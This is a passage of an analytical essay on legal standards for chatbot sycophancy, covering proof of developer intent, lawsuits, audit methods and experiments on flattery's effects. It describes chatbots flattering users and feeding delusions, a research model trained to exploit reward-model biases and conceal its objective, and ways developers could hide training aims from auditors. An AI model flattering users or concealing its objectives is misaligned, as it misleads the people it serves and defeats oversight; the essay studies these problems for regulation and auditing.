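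Some philosophers require even less. Carroll and colleagues cite Marcia Baron's view that a manipulator needn't be aware of any intent to manipulate, if they have some aim and are reckless about how they achieve it. A company that wants long sessions and doesn't care what produces them would fit that description. Legal systems also differ on whether intent is required. According to the same paper, financial market manipulation must be intentional to be illegal in the United States, but not in the United Kingdom.

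The third premise is the strongest because it answers the complaint that rules about replies are too vague. Opponents of AB 1064 gave the example of a seven-year-old who asks ChatGPT about Santa Claus. A developer can't predict how a court will judge millions of such replies, but it can decide not to train for flattery. A small startup can do this without paying for studies of its users. It also seems fair to reserve the harshest penalties for people who could easily have chosen otherwise.

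In practice, a company's aims are less clear than this suggests. An engineer may add a thumbs-up signal to make replies more useful while a product manager wants it for retention, and it isn't obvious whose aim counts as the company's. Retention was one of several reasons Meta's researchers gave for choosing hearts, so Meta's lawyers would also find it hard to tell whether that choice broke a rule against aiming at engagement.

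A rule about whether developers test for sycophancy and what they do with the results would also give them fair notice. They control those decisions, so they would have just as much warning as under a rule about purpose.

### Sycophancy that nobody sought

The most serious objection to an intent standard is that much sycophancy may be unintended. OpenAI describes the sycophancy in its April update as unintended. Small biases in ratings can grow during training without anyone noticing, and in the open models that Yang and colleagues studied, most of the sycophancy was present before preference training began. A law that punished only developers who wanted flattery would miss all of these cases, even though Maya would lose her savings whether or not the flattery was intended.

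One reply is that unintended harm is an accident, and negligence and product-liability law already deal with accidents. This is reasonable, and it fits American law, which treats intentional discrimination more severely but also covers some unintentional discrimination. But anyone who makes this reply has to accept that intent shouldn't be the only test for sycophancy. They also have to rely on negligence and product-liability law to cover harm done entirely through words, which courts have barely begun to consider.

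Another reply is to extend the standard to knowledge. After the April update and several years of research, no large developer can say it has never heard of sycophancy. But knowing that approval rewards can cause flattery is different from knowing that a particular chatbot flatters people. A knowledge test can also penalize companies for testing. Suppose two companies train chatbots that praise 30 of every 100 bad business plans. One tests its chatbot, gets the number down to 10, and releases it knowing about those 10. The other releases its chatbot at 30 without ever testing it. Only the first company has violated the rule, even though it was more careful.

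Recklessness handles this better. The careful company can explain why it accepted the remaining risk, for example because reducing it further made the chatbot needlessly harsh. The careless company can't, and it is liable if it was aware of the risk and chose not to investigate. Recklessness therefore gives developers the best reason to test of any intent standard.

The intent standard still can't help people in Pedro's position. A developer could run the standard sycophancy tests in good faith, pass them, and release a chatbot that encourages a small number of vulnerable users to take drugs. Nobody at the company would have wanted this, known about it or ignored a warning, so those users would have no claim under any version of the standard.

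## How training intent could be proven, gamed and audited

A company has to write down what it rewards to train a chatbot, so an investigator can find evidence that is often missing in a hiring case, where one manager may have decided without recording the reasons. But most of this evidence shows what the developer did, and proving intent usually requires showing why they did it.

### Records that could show intent

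A reward specification lists the signals a developer trains on and the weight of each. It might give 70% of the weight to rated quality and 30% to whether the user returns the next day. Rater instructions are the guidance people follow when choosing between replies. Launch criteria are the test scores a model needs before release. In an A/B test, a company randomly assigns users to one of two versions of a product and compares the results.

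The factors from *Arlington Heights*, the 1977 housing case, are convenient for sorting these records because courts already use them to infer a purpose that nobody admits.

| *Arlington Heights* heading | Records | What they can establish | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the effect | A/B test results | How much more one version flattered people, and whether they used it more | The version was also more useful |
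| History | Executive pay targets, results for earlier models | Managers gained from longer use, or had seen the problem before | Most consumer companies pay managers for growth |
| Sequence of events | Dated reward specifications | The company raised the weight on approval after learning that it produced flattery | It raised the weight for another reason |
| Departures from usual practice | Launch criteria, release approvals | Managers waived a test that the model had failed | The test was unreliable |
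| Statements from the time | Rater instructions, system prompts, internal warnings | The company asked for flattery, or knew about it | The wording was careless, or the warning was vague |

Rater instructions can be nearly conclusive evidence of intent, for example if they tell raters to prefer whichever reply makes the user feel brilliant. A system prompt that tells the chatbot never to discourage anyone would be almost as strong. A warning shows that the developer knew of a problem only if the warning was specific and reached someone who could act on it, so testers' comments that the model felt "slightly off" prove little about what OpenAI knew when it released its April 2025 update.

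Pay targets are weaker evidence of intent. Georgetown Law suggests asking whether the executives responsible for sycophancy earn more when users send more messages each day. If they do, they have a motive to tolerate flattery, but they could also increase daily messages by making the chatbot more accurate.

Several weak records can be convincing together. Suppose an investigator finds these entries in a developer's files:

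- **March 3:** An A/B test finds that version B praises weak business plans 40% of the time, compared with 25% for version A. More of version B's users come back the next week.
- **March 10:** The team doubles the weight on thumbs-up ratings, which it knows favour version B's style.
- **March 24:** The new model fails the company's sycophancy test, and a vice-president waives the result.

Although nobody wrote that they wanted flattery, a court could reasonably infer that the company chose the new weight at least partly because of the flattery. If the team had changed the weight before it ran the A/B test, that inference would mostly disappear, though the waiver would still show that the company knew about the flattery.

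### What plaintiffs allege about OpenAI

Lawsuits against OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT's users make many claims about the company's intent, but the claims describe several different states of mind. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), brought on behalf of a man who nearly died, alleges purpose, claiming that the company built GPT-4o "to maximize engagement" and used what it learned about his mental state to keep him hooked.

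Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, overruled his safety team and compressed months of safety testing into a week. It also quotes an employee who said the company planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. If true, these allegations would be better evidence of recklessness than of an intent to flatter users. In another case, Tech Justice Law (2025) alleges that Altman "knowingly accelerated" the launch while deliberately bypassing safety protocols.

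Fortune (2025) reported that Adam Raine's parents called his death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices". Under that wording, the company intended the design, but the harm was only foreseeable.

Rushed testing would count as a departure from usual practice, but the allegations about it concern GPT-4o's original launch in 2024 and its safety tests in general. More time wouldn't have exposed flattery unless somebody had planned to test for it.

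States have also sued, including Florida in June 2026, whose attorney general said OpenAI had suppressed internal safety warnings, according to Fortune (2026). Documents that proved this would be strong evidence of knowledge. Florida's complaint also cites OpenAI's April 2025 admission that GPT-4o had become overly supportive, PPC Land reports. The admission helps the state less than it appears to, because OpenAI blamed the flattery on too much attention to short-term feedback, which describes a mistake.

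The same complaint cites an analysis of 47,000 conversations in which ChatGPT told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no". A court can't tell whether that ratio reflects sycophancy, let alone intent, without knowing how many of the questions deserved a yes.

Eight more states sued OpenAI on October 14. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, write that the suits cite sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company was trying to manipulate users and make them dependent. The states are inferring purpose from the chatbot's behaviour. That inference is weak by itself, because rewarding a chatbot for approval during training can produce the same behaviour as a by-product.

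Most of the private plaintiffs' claims don't require proof of intent. The Raines' *First Amended Complaint*, for example, relies on product liability, negligence, unfair competition and wrongful death. Intent matters more to the amount they could win, because California allows punitive damages only with clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud. Malice includes despicable conduct in conscious disregard of other people's safety.

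These claims about OpenAI's state of mind were still allegations in early December 2026. Judge Ethan Schulman was overseeing 33 coordinated lawsuits in San Francisco, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The parties still disputed whether ChatGPT is a product, which affects whether product-liability law applies. Law360's *Emily Lyons v. OpenAi Foundation et al* (2025) records that a federal judge let a separate case over a murder-suicide continue in April, but that ruling concerned an overlapping state case, not intent.

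The Florida case against Character.AI produced no findings about intent either, because it settled before a jury could consider the company's documents.

### What juries found about Meta and YouTube

Two juries considered internal documents in social media cases in 2026. In Los Angeles, a 20-year-old woman known as Kaley said that Instagram and YouTube had addicted her as a child and worsened her depression and anxiety. Her lawyers showed the jury a Meta document about winning teenagers that said "we must bring them in as tweens". Another memo reported that 11-year-olds were four times as likely to keep returning to Instagram as to competing apps, although Instagram's minimum age was 13. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, answered that safety had always been a priority and that people wouldn't keep using a product that gave them a bad experience, according to Michigan Public's *Jury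 orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026).

The jury awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages. News reports described this as a finding that the companies had designed their platforms to hook children, but the jury's formal answers on liability were narrower. On the form for YouTube, in the Superior Court of California's *Verdict Form* (2026), jurors had to decide whether the company was negligent and whether it knew, or should reasonably have known, that its design was likely to be dangerous to minors. None of the form's seven questions was about whether YouTube wanted children to become addicted.

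The punitive damages required more. Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Verdicts Against Meta and YouTube Signal New Era* (2026) reports that the jury found both companies had acted with malice, oppression and fraud. Malice includes conscious disregard of safety, so even that finding needn't mean that anyone intended the harm. The verdict isn't final. The trial judge refused to order a new trial in June, and both companies appealed in July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

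In New Mexico, a jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading consumers about the safety of its platforms. The law firm Crowell & Moring cites testimony that Meta encrypted chats by default despite internal warnings that this would make child predators harder to investigate. Internal warnings are especially useful in a deception case because a jury can compare them with what the company told the public. A jury could use a chatbot developer's own sycophancy tests in the same way if the developer had advertised honest feedback.

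In August, Meta agreed to pay 47 states up to $17.1 billion, according to News From The States' *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B* (2026). Law360's *Meta Makes $17B Deal With States Over Child Harms* reports that the deal came in the middle of a trial over whether the company had hidden or played down harm to minors. The trial therefore ended without a verdict on what the company knew.

Documents like these are less useful for proving that a chatbot's developer intended flattery. A memo about bringing in tweens shows that a company wanted to keep young users. A similar memo from a chatbot company would show that it wanted long conversations, but a plaintiff would still have to connect that aim to flattery.

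### Whether an objective is easier to inspect than a mind

Some legal scholars and computer scientists are optimistic about proving what an algorithm's makers were doing. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) argues that discrimination should be easier to prove when an employer uses an algorithm than when a manager decides. A manager may lie, or may not know why she preferred one candidate. An investigator can find out exactly what an algorithm was trained to predict and which data it learned from, then change one fact about an applicant and see whether the result changes.

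Their argument depends on distinguishing two programs. The screener scores applicants. The trainer uses past data to build a screener that predicts some outcome as well as possible. If a company sets the trainer to predict which salespeople will bring in the most revenue, that choice is on record, and a court can consider whether it was reasonable.

Investigators have to run the screener; Kleinberg and colleagues don't claim that anyone can understand it by reading its code. The company must also have kept the training data and other components, which the researchers want the law to require. They warn that without such safeguards, discrimination could become even harder to detect than it is now.

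Part of the argument applies well to chatbots. A reward specification is a choice of objective, and an investigator can read it. Meta's researchers, for instance, recorded how much weight each version gave to hearts. Investigators can also repeat a question with one fact changed. They might ask for an assessment of Maya's houseplant plan a few hundred times when it is described as hers and a few hundred times when it is described as a stranger's, then compare the answers.

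But a chatbot's objective is harder to interpret than sales revenue. Much of it sits in a reward model, which is a large network of numbers, none of them labelled as flattery. Nobody can tell from a harmless-sounding goal like "Give the replies that people prefer" whether the reward model favours praise. The objective is also only one influence on the chatbot's behaviour, so an investigator would have to examine the example answers used in supervised fine-tuning too.

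The larger difficulty is that even a clear objective doesn't explain why people chose it. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that the humans who build an algorithm are its "Achilles' heel". Inspecting the system would show what the company rewarded, but a "because of" test would still require evidence of the company's reasons, such as internal emails.

### How a developer could hide its aim

The simplest way to disguise training intent is to rename the training target. A company could reward replies that get another message from the user, as Chai did, and call the result "satisfaction", reasoning that people answer replies they like. An investigator should ignore the label and look at how the company calculates the score. If the score rises whenever a conversation gets longer, regardless of how users rate the conversation, it is an engagement reward.

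A developer can also buy preference data from a supplier that writes the rater instructions, and then truthfully say that it never asked anyone to prefer flattery. Buying data isn't suspicious in itself, but it would look worse if the developer had tried five datasets and kept the one that made users return most often. The relevant evidence is in the purchase order, the supplier's instructions and the developer's comparison of the datasets.

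A developer can also train a model to flatter without using rewards, by collecting replies from a chatbot that already flatters people and using them as examples for supervised fine-tuning. The new model learns to imitate the flattery, while its reward specification is blank or shows nothing wrong. To detect this, an auditor would need to know where the examples came from and whether the developer had filtered them. A developer that didn't know the older chatbot flattered people would have no bad intent, even if its product behaved the same way.

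A company might instead keep few records. Managers can discuss user retention aloud rather than in writing, and a team can delete its test results every month. Once a company expects a lawsuit, it must preserve relevant evidence. If it fails to preserve electronic records because it wants to keep them from the other side, the US federal rules let the judge tell the jury to presume that the records were unfavourable. But these rules don't help when the records never existed, for example because the company never measured flattery.

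The social media verdicts may discourage companies from studying harm, because doing so creates evidence against them. Companies would do better to follow Crowell & Moring's advice and document the reasoning and safety considerations behind their designs. That could produce honest records, but also memos written mainly for a future jury. An explanation that a team wrote before seeing the test results deserves more weight than one a lawyer added afterwards.

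### Choosing the version that keeps people coming back

A developer can also make a chatbot more sycophantic without changing any reward, by training many versions, testing each on real users, and releasing the one with the best retention.

Suppose it has 20 candidates, and that their scores for both retention and sycophancy follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The correlation between the two scores is 0.5. This number is invented, and the true one may differ between products. The expected effect of choosing the most retentive candidate takes two steps to calculate:

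1. On average, the highest of 20 scores from a normal distribution is about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean.
2. With a correlation of 0.5, a candidate that is one standard deviation higher on retention is on average half a standard deviation higher on sycophancy. So the expected increase in sycophancy is 1.87 × 0.5, or about 0.93 standard deviations.

If the candidates praise weak business plans 30% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the released version will praise about 35% of them. If the company does this for five releases in a row, and each new batch of candidates varies around the previous release in the same way, the expected rate will be about 53% by the fifth release, even though none of the 100 training runs included engagement in its reward.

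The correlation matters more than the number of candidates. Testing 100 candidates instead of 20 would raise the gain per release only from 0.93 to about 1.25 standard deviations. If the correlation were 0.2, the gain with 20 candidates would be 0.37.

Choosing which model version to release leaves evidence if the company keeps the scores of the versions it rejected. If its choices had nothing to do with retention, the chance of it picking the version with the highest retention score out of 20 candidates five times in a row would be one in 3.2 million. An auditor who found that pattern could be confident that retention, or something closely related to it, drove the releases. To show that the company wanted flattery, or knew that retention and flattery went together, the auditor would also need to find a sycophancy score next to the retention score in the file the managers used.

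A developer acting in good faith could screen out the more sycophantic half of the candidates, then release the one with the highest retention among the rest. That version would be about half a standard deviation less sycophantic than the average candidate. Its retention would still be about one standard deviation above average, compared with 1.87 without screening. A company that had both scores but didn't screen would have to explain why the extra retention was worth the added sycophancy.

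### Auditing records, reward models and training

A document audit compares what a company wrote with what it did. The auditor checks the reward specification against the settings and logs of the training run. She traces each release to the person who approved it, and looks for failed tests and waivers. Georgetown Law (2025) recommends making several of these steps routine. Companies would publish their approval process, record who authorized each release, and check whether their training data rewards agreement or flattery, even implicitly. Independent auditors would examine the models, and government agencies would at least be able to review their work.

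The auditor can also test the reward model directly. She writes several hundred prompts and, for each, a flattering reply and a candid one that is equally long and well written. If the reward model scores the flattering replies higher on average, training with it will tend to favour flattery on those prompts.

Warmth can easily distort this test, so it helps to write a third reply that is both candid and kind. Suppose the average scores for replies to people like Maya are as follows:

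| Reply | Average score |
|---|---|
| Candid and cold | 1.0 |
| Candid and warm | 1.6 |
| Flattering and warm | 1.7 |

Most of the 0.7 gap between the first and last replies comes from warmth. Flattery itself adds 0.1, which by the usual formula corresponds to people preferring the flattering reply about 52% of the time. Comparing only the first and last replies would suggest a much larger bias towards flattery, with a preference of 67%. A small gap can still matter under strong training pressure, as Shapira and colleagues showed. An average can also hide a larger bias on some topics, so auditors should report results by topic, particularly for health, money and relationships.

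A developer can measure how much a suspect signal contributed to the finished chatbot, which neither test does, by retraining from the same starting point without the signal and comparing the two versions. If the original praises weak plans 30% of the time and the retrained version 18%, the signal added about 12 percentage points. Training is partly random, so a careful auditor would repeat both runs. Meta's experiment had a similar design, since one of its versions gave hearts a weight of zero.

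Retraining a large model is expensive, and the results can be misleading when changes interact. In an update that combines several changes, as OpenAI's did in April 2025, removing one might make little difference if the others are enough to produce flattery. A result of 12 points prevents the developer from blaming the flattery entirely on pre-training, but it doesn't prove intent. If the company had run the same comparison before release, that would show that it knew about the effect.

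### Searching for a hidden objective

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes an Anthropic experiment that tested whether auditors could discover a model's learned objective without being told it. The researchers trained a model to get high scores from reward models, regardless of what users would have wanted. They first used invented documents about 52 biases that reward models supposedly have, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. Then they trained the model to exploit most of those biases and to avoid revealing its objective when asked. The model put chocolate in recipes where it didn't belong, and it also exploited some biases that had appeared only in the documents.

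Four teams then had three days to work out what was wrong with the model. Three had its training data and its weights, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour, and all three found the objective. They searched the training data, questioned the model in unusual ways, and used software that breaks its internal activity into recognizable concepts. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and read its replies, and it failed.

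This result is encouraging for audits with deep access and discouraging for the rest. But only one team had restricted access, so the experiment can't show whether the missing weights or the missing data mattered more. The task may also have been easier than a real audit, because the training data contained documents describing the biases that the model exploited. A developer that secretly selected its releases by user retention would leave no such documents in the training data.

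The teams were also looking for the model's objective, which isn't the same as the developer's. Anthropic planted this objective as an exercise for auditors, but no one could have told from the weights whether it was put there for that purpose or to deceive customers.

### What auditors can see now

Most outside researchers who study a commercial chatbot are in the fourth team's position. They can measure how often it flatters people, but they need the company's consent or a legal order to see the reward model, the rater instructions or the rejected versions.

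State attorneys general can subpoena an AI company's records. *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (Harvey, 2026) reports that New York's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI on behalf of 42 states on June 12, 2026. The subpoena demands records about how the company keeps users engaged and also covers sycophancy, according to Ynetnews' *IPO-bound OpenAI hit with new probe over ChatGPT safety practices*. A subpoena doesn't imply that the evidence it requests exists. The audits that California will require from 2029 cover a company's policies and how it tested its safeguards, so they may never examine its reward model.

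People who sue can demand documents too, but trade secrecy limits what they get. A reward model is valuable largely because competitors don't have it, so a developer can plausibly call it a trade secret. In California, where many of the OpenAI cases are pending, plaintiffs must then show that they need the information to prove their case. In *Bridgestone/Firestone v. Superior Court* (1992), an appeals court refused to make a tyre company disclose its rubber formulas to people who had sued over an accident, because they hadn't shown that need. Plaintiffs who have to prove what the company rewarded would have a much better argument for seeing the reward model than those who allege only negligence, who might fail for the same reason.

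Even when a court orders disclosure, it can restrict who sees the material. A plaintiff's expert might examine the reward model but be barred from telling other victims, researchers or regulators what she found. If the case then settles, the public may never learn her findings.

Matched-reply tests can get around some of this secrecy. The auditor can send her replies to the company, watch it run the reward model on its own computers, and take away only the scores. She would need to be sure that the company hadn't substituted a cleaner reward model. A digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if any part of a file changes, could assure her of this if the company had to give it to a regulator on the day training began.

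## Judging by observed effect: what has been measured and the case for it

To apply an effect standard, an investigator needs to know what the flattery changed for users, compared with what would have happened without it. She doesn't need the developer's reward model or emails. Researchers have run several large experiments on this since 2025, and the results seem to conflict. In some, a flattering chatbot made people more certain and less willing to apologize. In another, people who consulted a flattering chatbot made slightly better decisions than those who consulted nobody.

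### What could count as an effect

A law could count anything from a change of mind to a serious illness. The evidence is weaker for the worse harms.

| Effect | In Maya's case | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Changed belief | She comes to think that her houseplant plan will work. | Experiments, which find small shifts or none |
| Excess confidence | She already thought so, and is now certain. | Experiments, with increases in several but not all |
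| Worse decision | She resigns. | Experiments with small stakes, in which ordinary AI advice helped on average |
| Damaged relationship | She falls out with her sister, who called the plan reckless. | Experiments on intentions and satisfaction, not on actual break-ups |
| Dependence | She stops asking anyone else for advice. | Experiments on people's preferences, lasting up to three weeks |
| Illness | She stops sleeping and develops delusions about her destiny in business. | Mostly individual cases |

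A changed belief may do no harm, since Maya could become sure of her plan and still keep her job. But a law that applies only after she resigns or falls ill has to rely on the more limited evidence lower in the table.

### Beliefs and confidence

Short conversations with a sycophantic chatbot can make political opinions slightly more extreme. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the first, in which 1,083 Americans talked to GPT-4o. Some discussed gun control with the ordinary chatbot, some with a version told to validate their views, and some with a version told to question them. A control group talked about owning dogs and cats.

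Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, reports that the validating chatbot made attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised certainty by 4.04 points. The questioning chatbot made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme. The ordinary chatbot didn't significantly increase extremity, which the researchers hadn't expected.

Their third experiment separated the effect of validation from the effect of facts. Chatbots that offered facts supporting the user's view made attitudes more extreme than chatbots that offered facts against it. When the chatbots offered no facts, there was no such difference between validating users and disagreeing with them. Validation mostly made the conversation more enjoyable. Laws like New York's and California's, which target flattery and praise, may therefore not cover a chatbot that never praises anyone but could still entrench opinions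 by mentioning only the facts that support them.

A chatbot can also inflate people's confidence while giving only true examples. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) gave 557 people a version of a classic puzzle, in which they had to guess the rule behind the numbers 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but people tend to guess something narrower, such as "even numbers that go up by two". Over three rounds, a chatbot showed participants number sequences that obeyed the true rule, and they stated their current guess and their confidence in it from 0 to 100.

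| How the chatbot chose its examples | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random, ignoring the guess | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions (ordinary GPT-5.1) | 5.9% | +5.4 |

Random examples worked best because they often broke the pattern people had in mind. About one in six people who saw random examples left without giving a final confidence rating, far more than in the group whose examples fitted their guess. But even if none of those who left would have found the rule, about a quarter of the random-example group would still have succeeded.

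Batista and Griffiths also show mathematically that a perfectly rational person can be misled in this way. Suppose a participant thinks there is a 60% chance that the rule is "going up by two" and a 40% chance that it is "any even numbers". The chatbot shows her 8-10-12. If she assumes that it picked this sequence at random from those that fit the rule, the sequence might be ten times as likely under the narrower rule. Her odds of 1.5 to 1 then become 15 to 1, and her confidence rises to 94%. But the chatbot picked the sequence to fit her guess and would have shown it whichever rule was true, so her confidence should have stayed at 60%.

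A fifth group used a chatbot told to validate people enthusiastically, and 11.8% of them found the rule, about twice the share with the ordinary chatbot, so praise wasn't the main problem here either. An effect standard could cover a well-chosen set of true examples, which a standard that forbids false or flattering outputs would not.

### Decisions and work

Conlon and Schwardmann studied decisions rather than opinions and found that flattering advice brought people's choices closer together. Each participant faced ten of 30 tasks, such as sharing money with a stranger, investing, or estimating a tax bill. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one told to help them feel confident in their leaning.

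People who leaned in opposite directions and decided alone ended up about one standard deviation apart. The ordinary chatbot closed about a fifth of that gap (0.22 standard deviations). It also improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations in tasks with a correct answer. When the researchers described the experiment to 249 specialists in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, 82% predicted that the chatbot would push people further apart.

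The more sycophantic chatbot removed nearly all of this convergence. Its bias toward arguments for the person's own side was 59 percentage points instead of 29, and people who used it ended up about as far apart as people who had decided alone.

Conlon and Schwardmann think the ordinary chatbot made people's choices converge because it gave them information and they allowed for its slant. Choices converged more when the chatbot stated more facts, and less when it was more agreeable or flattering. They also converged more among people who used AI at least weekly, who may have learned to discount its praise. If that is right, the people most at risk are those who haven't learned how much chatbots flatter.

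Convergence isn't always an improvement. There is no correct amount of $3 to give to a stranger, so a generous person and a cautious one may both move toward the middle without either choosing better. The stakes were also small, and the researchers accept that sycophancy could have stronger effects on decisions tied to a person's identity, which may include quitting a job to start a business.

Sycophancy made little difference in another study of everyday tasks. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, had 198 people write two emails, one of them a complaint about noisy neighbours. They then revised them with feedback from an ordinary chatbot, a candid one, or one of two sycophantic ones. The emails improved by about 0.3 points on a scale from 0 to 5, and the final versions were about equally good whichever chatbot people had used. In a companion study, 200 people discussed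 questions such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, and they changed their opinions about equally often with all four chatbots. Writing an email to a landlord may be too easy a task for bad feedback to do much harm.

### Relationships and dependence

The largest effects come from experiments about quarrels. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first compared advice from 11 AI models with advice from people. The models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The forum had judged all of these writers to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases on average.

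They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being in one of these disputes and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their lives for eight rounds with a chatbot that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. Participants then rated, on a seven-point scale, how right they had been and how willing they were to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship.

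| Experiment | Effect of approval on belief in being right | Effect of approval on willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral tone (804 people) | +2.07 points (62%) | −1.34 points (28%) |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI (801 people) | +1.55 points (43%) | −1.04 points (21%) |
| Real conflict, live chat (800 people) | +1.03 points (25%) | −0.49 points (10%) |

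The effects were smallest, but still clear, in the live chats, which most resemble ordinary use. Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute. Half of those who had received approval apologized or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of those who hadn't.

Tone made no detectable difference to how sure people were that they were right or how willing they were to make amends. Labelling the reply as AI-written didn't help either, although people trusted labelled replies less. A developer therefore can't expect to solve the problem by making the tone less warm or telling users they are talking to an AI.

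*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, by Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues, includes a three-week trial in which 1,364 people either used no chatbot or had 12 conversations with one that was sycophantic, neutral or challenging. The conversations were about personal matters, such as whether to end a friendship. People with the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with their real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for people with the neutral one, but they didn't spend less time with others.

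The reason may be that the chatbot raised people's expectations. Users of the neutral chatbot felt better understood by other people than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points. The gap was only 0.13 points for users of the sycophantic chatbot, who became nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask friends and family. In a separate experiment with 592 people, a single sycophantic conversation led participants to expect that a friend or relative would take more effort to understand them.

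A difference of 0.19 points in satisfaction is small, and the researchers had registered the measure as exploratory. They found no difference between the chatbots in users' emotional well-being. The evidence of dependence is indirect. Cheng and colleagues found that people were about 13% more willing to return to the approving chatbot, but someone can want to return to a chatbot without depending on it. Neither study tested whether users would have found it hard to stop using the chatbot.

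### Compared with what?

Much of the apparent conflict between these results comes from the baseline, the thing that researchers compare with the sycophantic chatbot.

| Baseline | What the comparison can show | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot, or a chat about something else | Whether using the chatbot leaves people worse off | Ordinary chatbots improved some decisions and didn't significantly harden political views. Chatbots told to be more sycophantic did worse. |
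| A neutral chatbot, or examples chosen at random | Whether affirming the user does harm | Social satisfaction was slightly lower, and far fewer people found a hidden rule. |
| A critical chatbot | Whether people would do better with more pushback | People were much more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologize. |
| A human adviser | Whether the chatbot is worse than the person it replaces | Chatbots endorsed users more often, but none of these experiments compared the effects on users. |

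In the live chats about quarrels, for example, the reported difference implies that people's average rating of how right they were was about 4.2 after disapproval and 5.2 after approval. People who had consulted nobody might also have averaged 4.2, in which case the approval produced the whole difference. But they might have averaged 5.2, because most people enter a quarrel thinking they are right. The approval would then have changed nothing, and the difference would have come from criticism that made people reconsider.

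Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral baseline. They had found that people often took "neutral" replies as approval. Ibrahim and colleagues compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one in a study of 1,099 people. After one conversation about a conflict, the sycophantic chatbot didn't make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. This suggests that criticism produced some of the difference in the earlier experiments, although blaming someone isn't quite the opposite of being willing to apologize.

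Together, the experiments suggest that more sycophancy usually leaves people worse off than less sycophancy, but that an ordinary, somewhat sycophantic chatbot can still leave them better off than no chatbot.

The fairest comparison for a rule against sycophancy is usually with a less sycophantic version of the same chatbot. If regulators compared chatbots only with having no chatbot, a company could add harmful flattery to a useful product until the harm cancelled out the benefit. Drug regulators wouldn't accept an avoidable impurity in a medicine just because patients were still better off taking it.

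Compensation for one person is different, because a court has to ask what she would otherwise have done. If Maya would have asked her sister, the court has to compare the chatbot with a human adviser, and the evidence is weakest for that comparison. Approving replies had about the same effect whether the researchers attributed them to a human or to an AI, so a flattering sister might have done as much damage as the chatbot. But the comparison of 11 models suggests that people are less likely than chatbots to give flattering advice.

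### Delusions and other severe harm

Most of the evidence that sycophancy contributes to delusions, self-harm or suicide comes from individual cases, such as the ChatGPT user who stopped taking medication and the deaths that led to lawsuits against OpenAI and Character.AI. Transcripts can show that a chatbot encouraged someone, but not what would have happened if it hadn't. People who are becoming ill may also be more likely to seek out a chatbot that agrees with them.

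The United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* summarizes a mathematical model of what researchers call "delusional spiraling". For example, a user suggests that she has found a secret pattern in stock prices, and the chatbot agrees. She becomes more confident and proposes a bolder version, and the chatbot agrees again. In the model, even a user who updates her beliefs perfectly rationally can spiral. This shows that spiraling is possible and that someone need not be gullible or unwell to be vulnerable, but it doesn't show how common spiraling is.

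Neither case reports nor experiments are likely to settle soon whether sycophancy causes psychosis. Suppose, for illustration, that two in 10,000 adults develop a psychotic illness each year for reasons unrelated to AI. Among a billion chatbot users, that would be 200,000 people a year, and many of them would have worrying transcripts even if chatbots had no effect. If sycophancy raised the rate by 5%, it would make another 10,000 people ill each year. But a three-week trial of 1,400 people would probably contain no cases of psychosis, and no ethics board would let researchers try to induce delusions.

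An effect standard that required experimental proof would therefore be least useful against the most serious harms. A regulator could treat milder effects, such as rising certainty in a false belief, as warning signs. This is a reasonable precaution, but nobody has yet shown that chatbots that produce more of these milder effects also produce more illness.

### The same loss whatever the aim

The simplest argument for an effect standard is that Maya lost her savings whether or not the developer wanted to flatter her. In the number puzzle, Batista and Griffiths deliberately told one chatbot to confirm people's guesses, and nobody told the ordinary chatbot to. An intent standard would treat the two very differently. But 8.4% of people found the rule with the first and 5.9% with the second, a difference that could easily be chance, and confidence rose by similar amounts in both groups.

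Good intentions needn't excuse the harm, as in *Griggs*, but a company that flattered users on purpose may deserve a higher penalty, since its aim may be part of the injury. People resent a deliberate shove more than an accidental one, and Maya might feel worse if she learned that the company had planned the praise to keep her typing.

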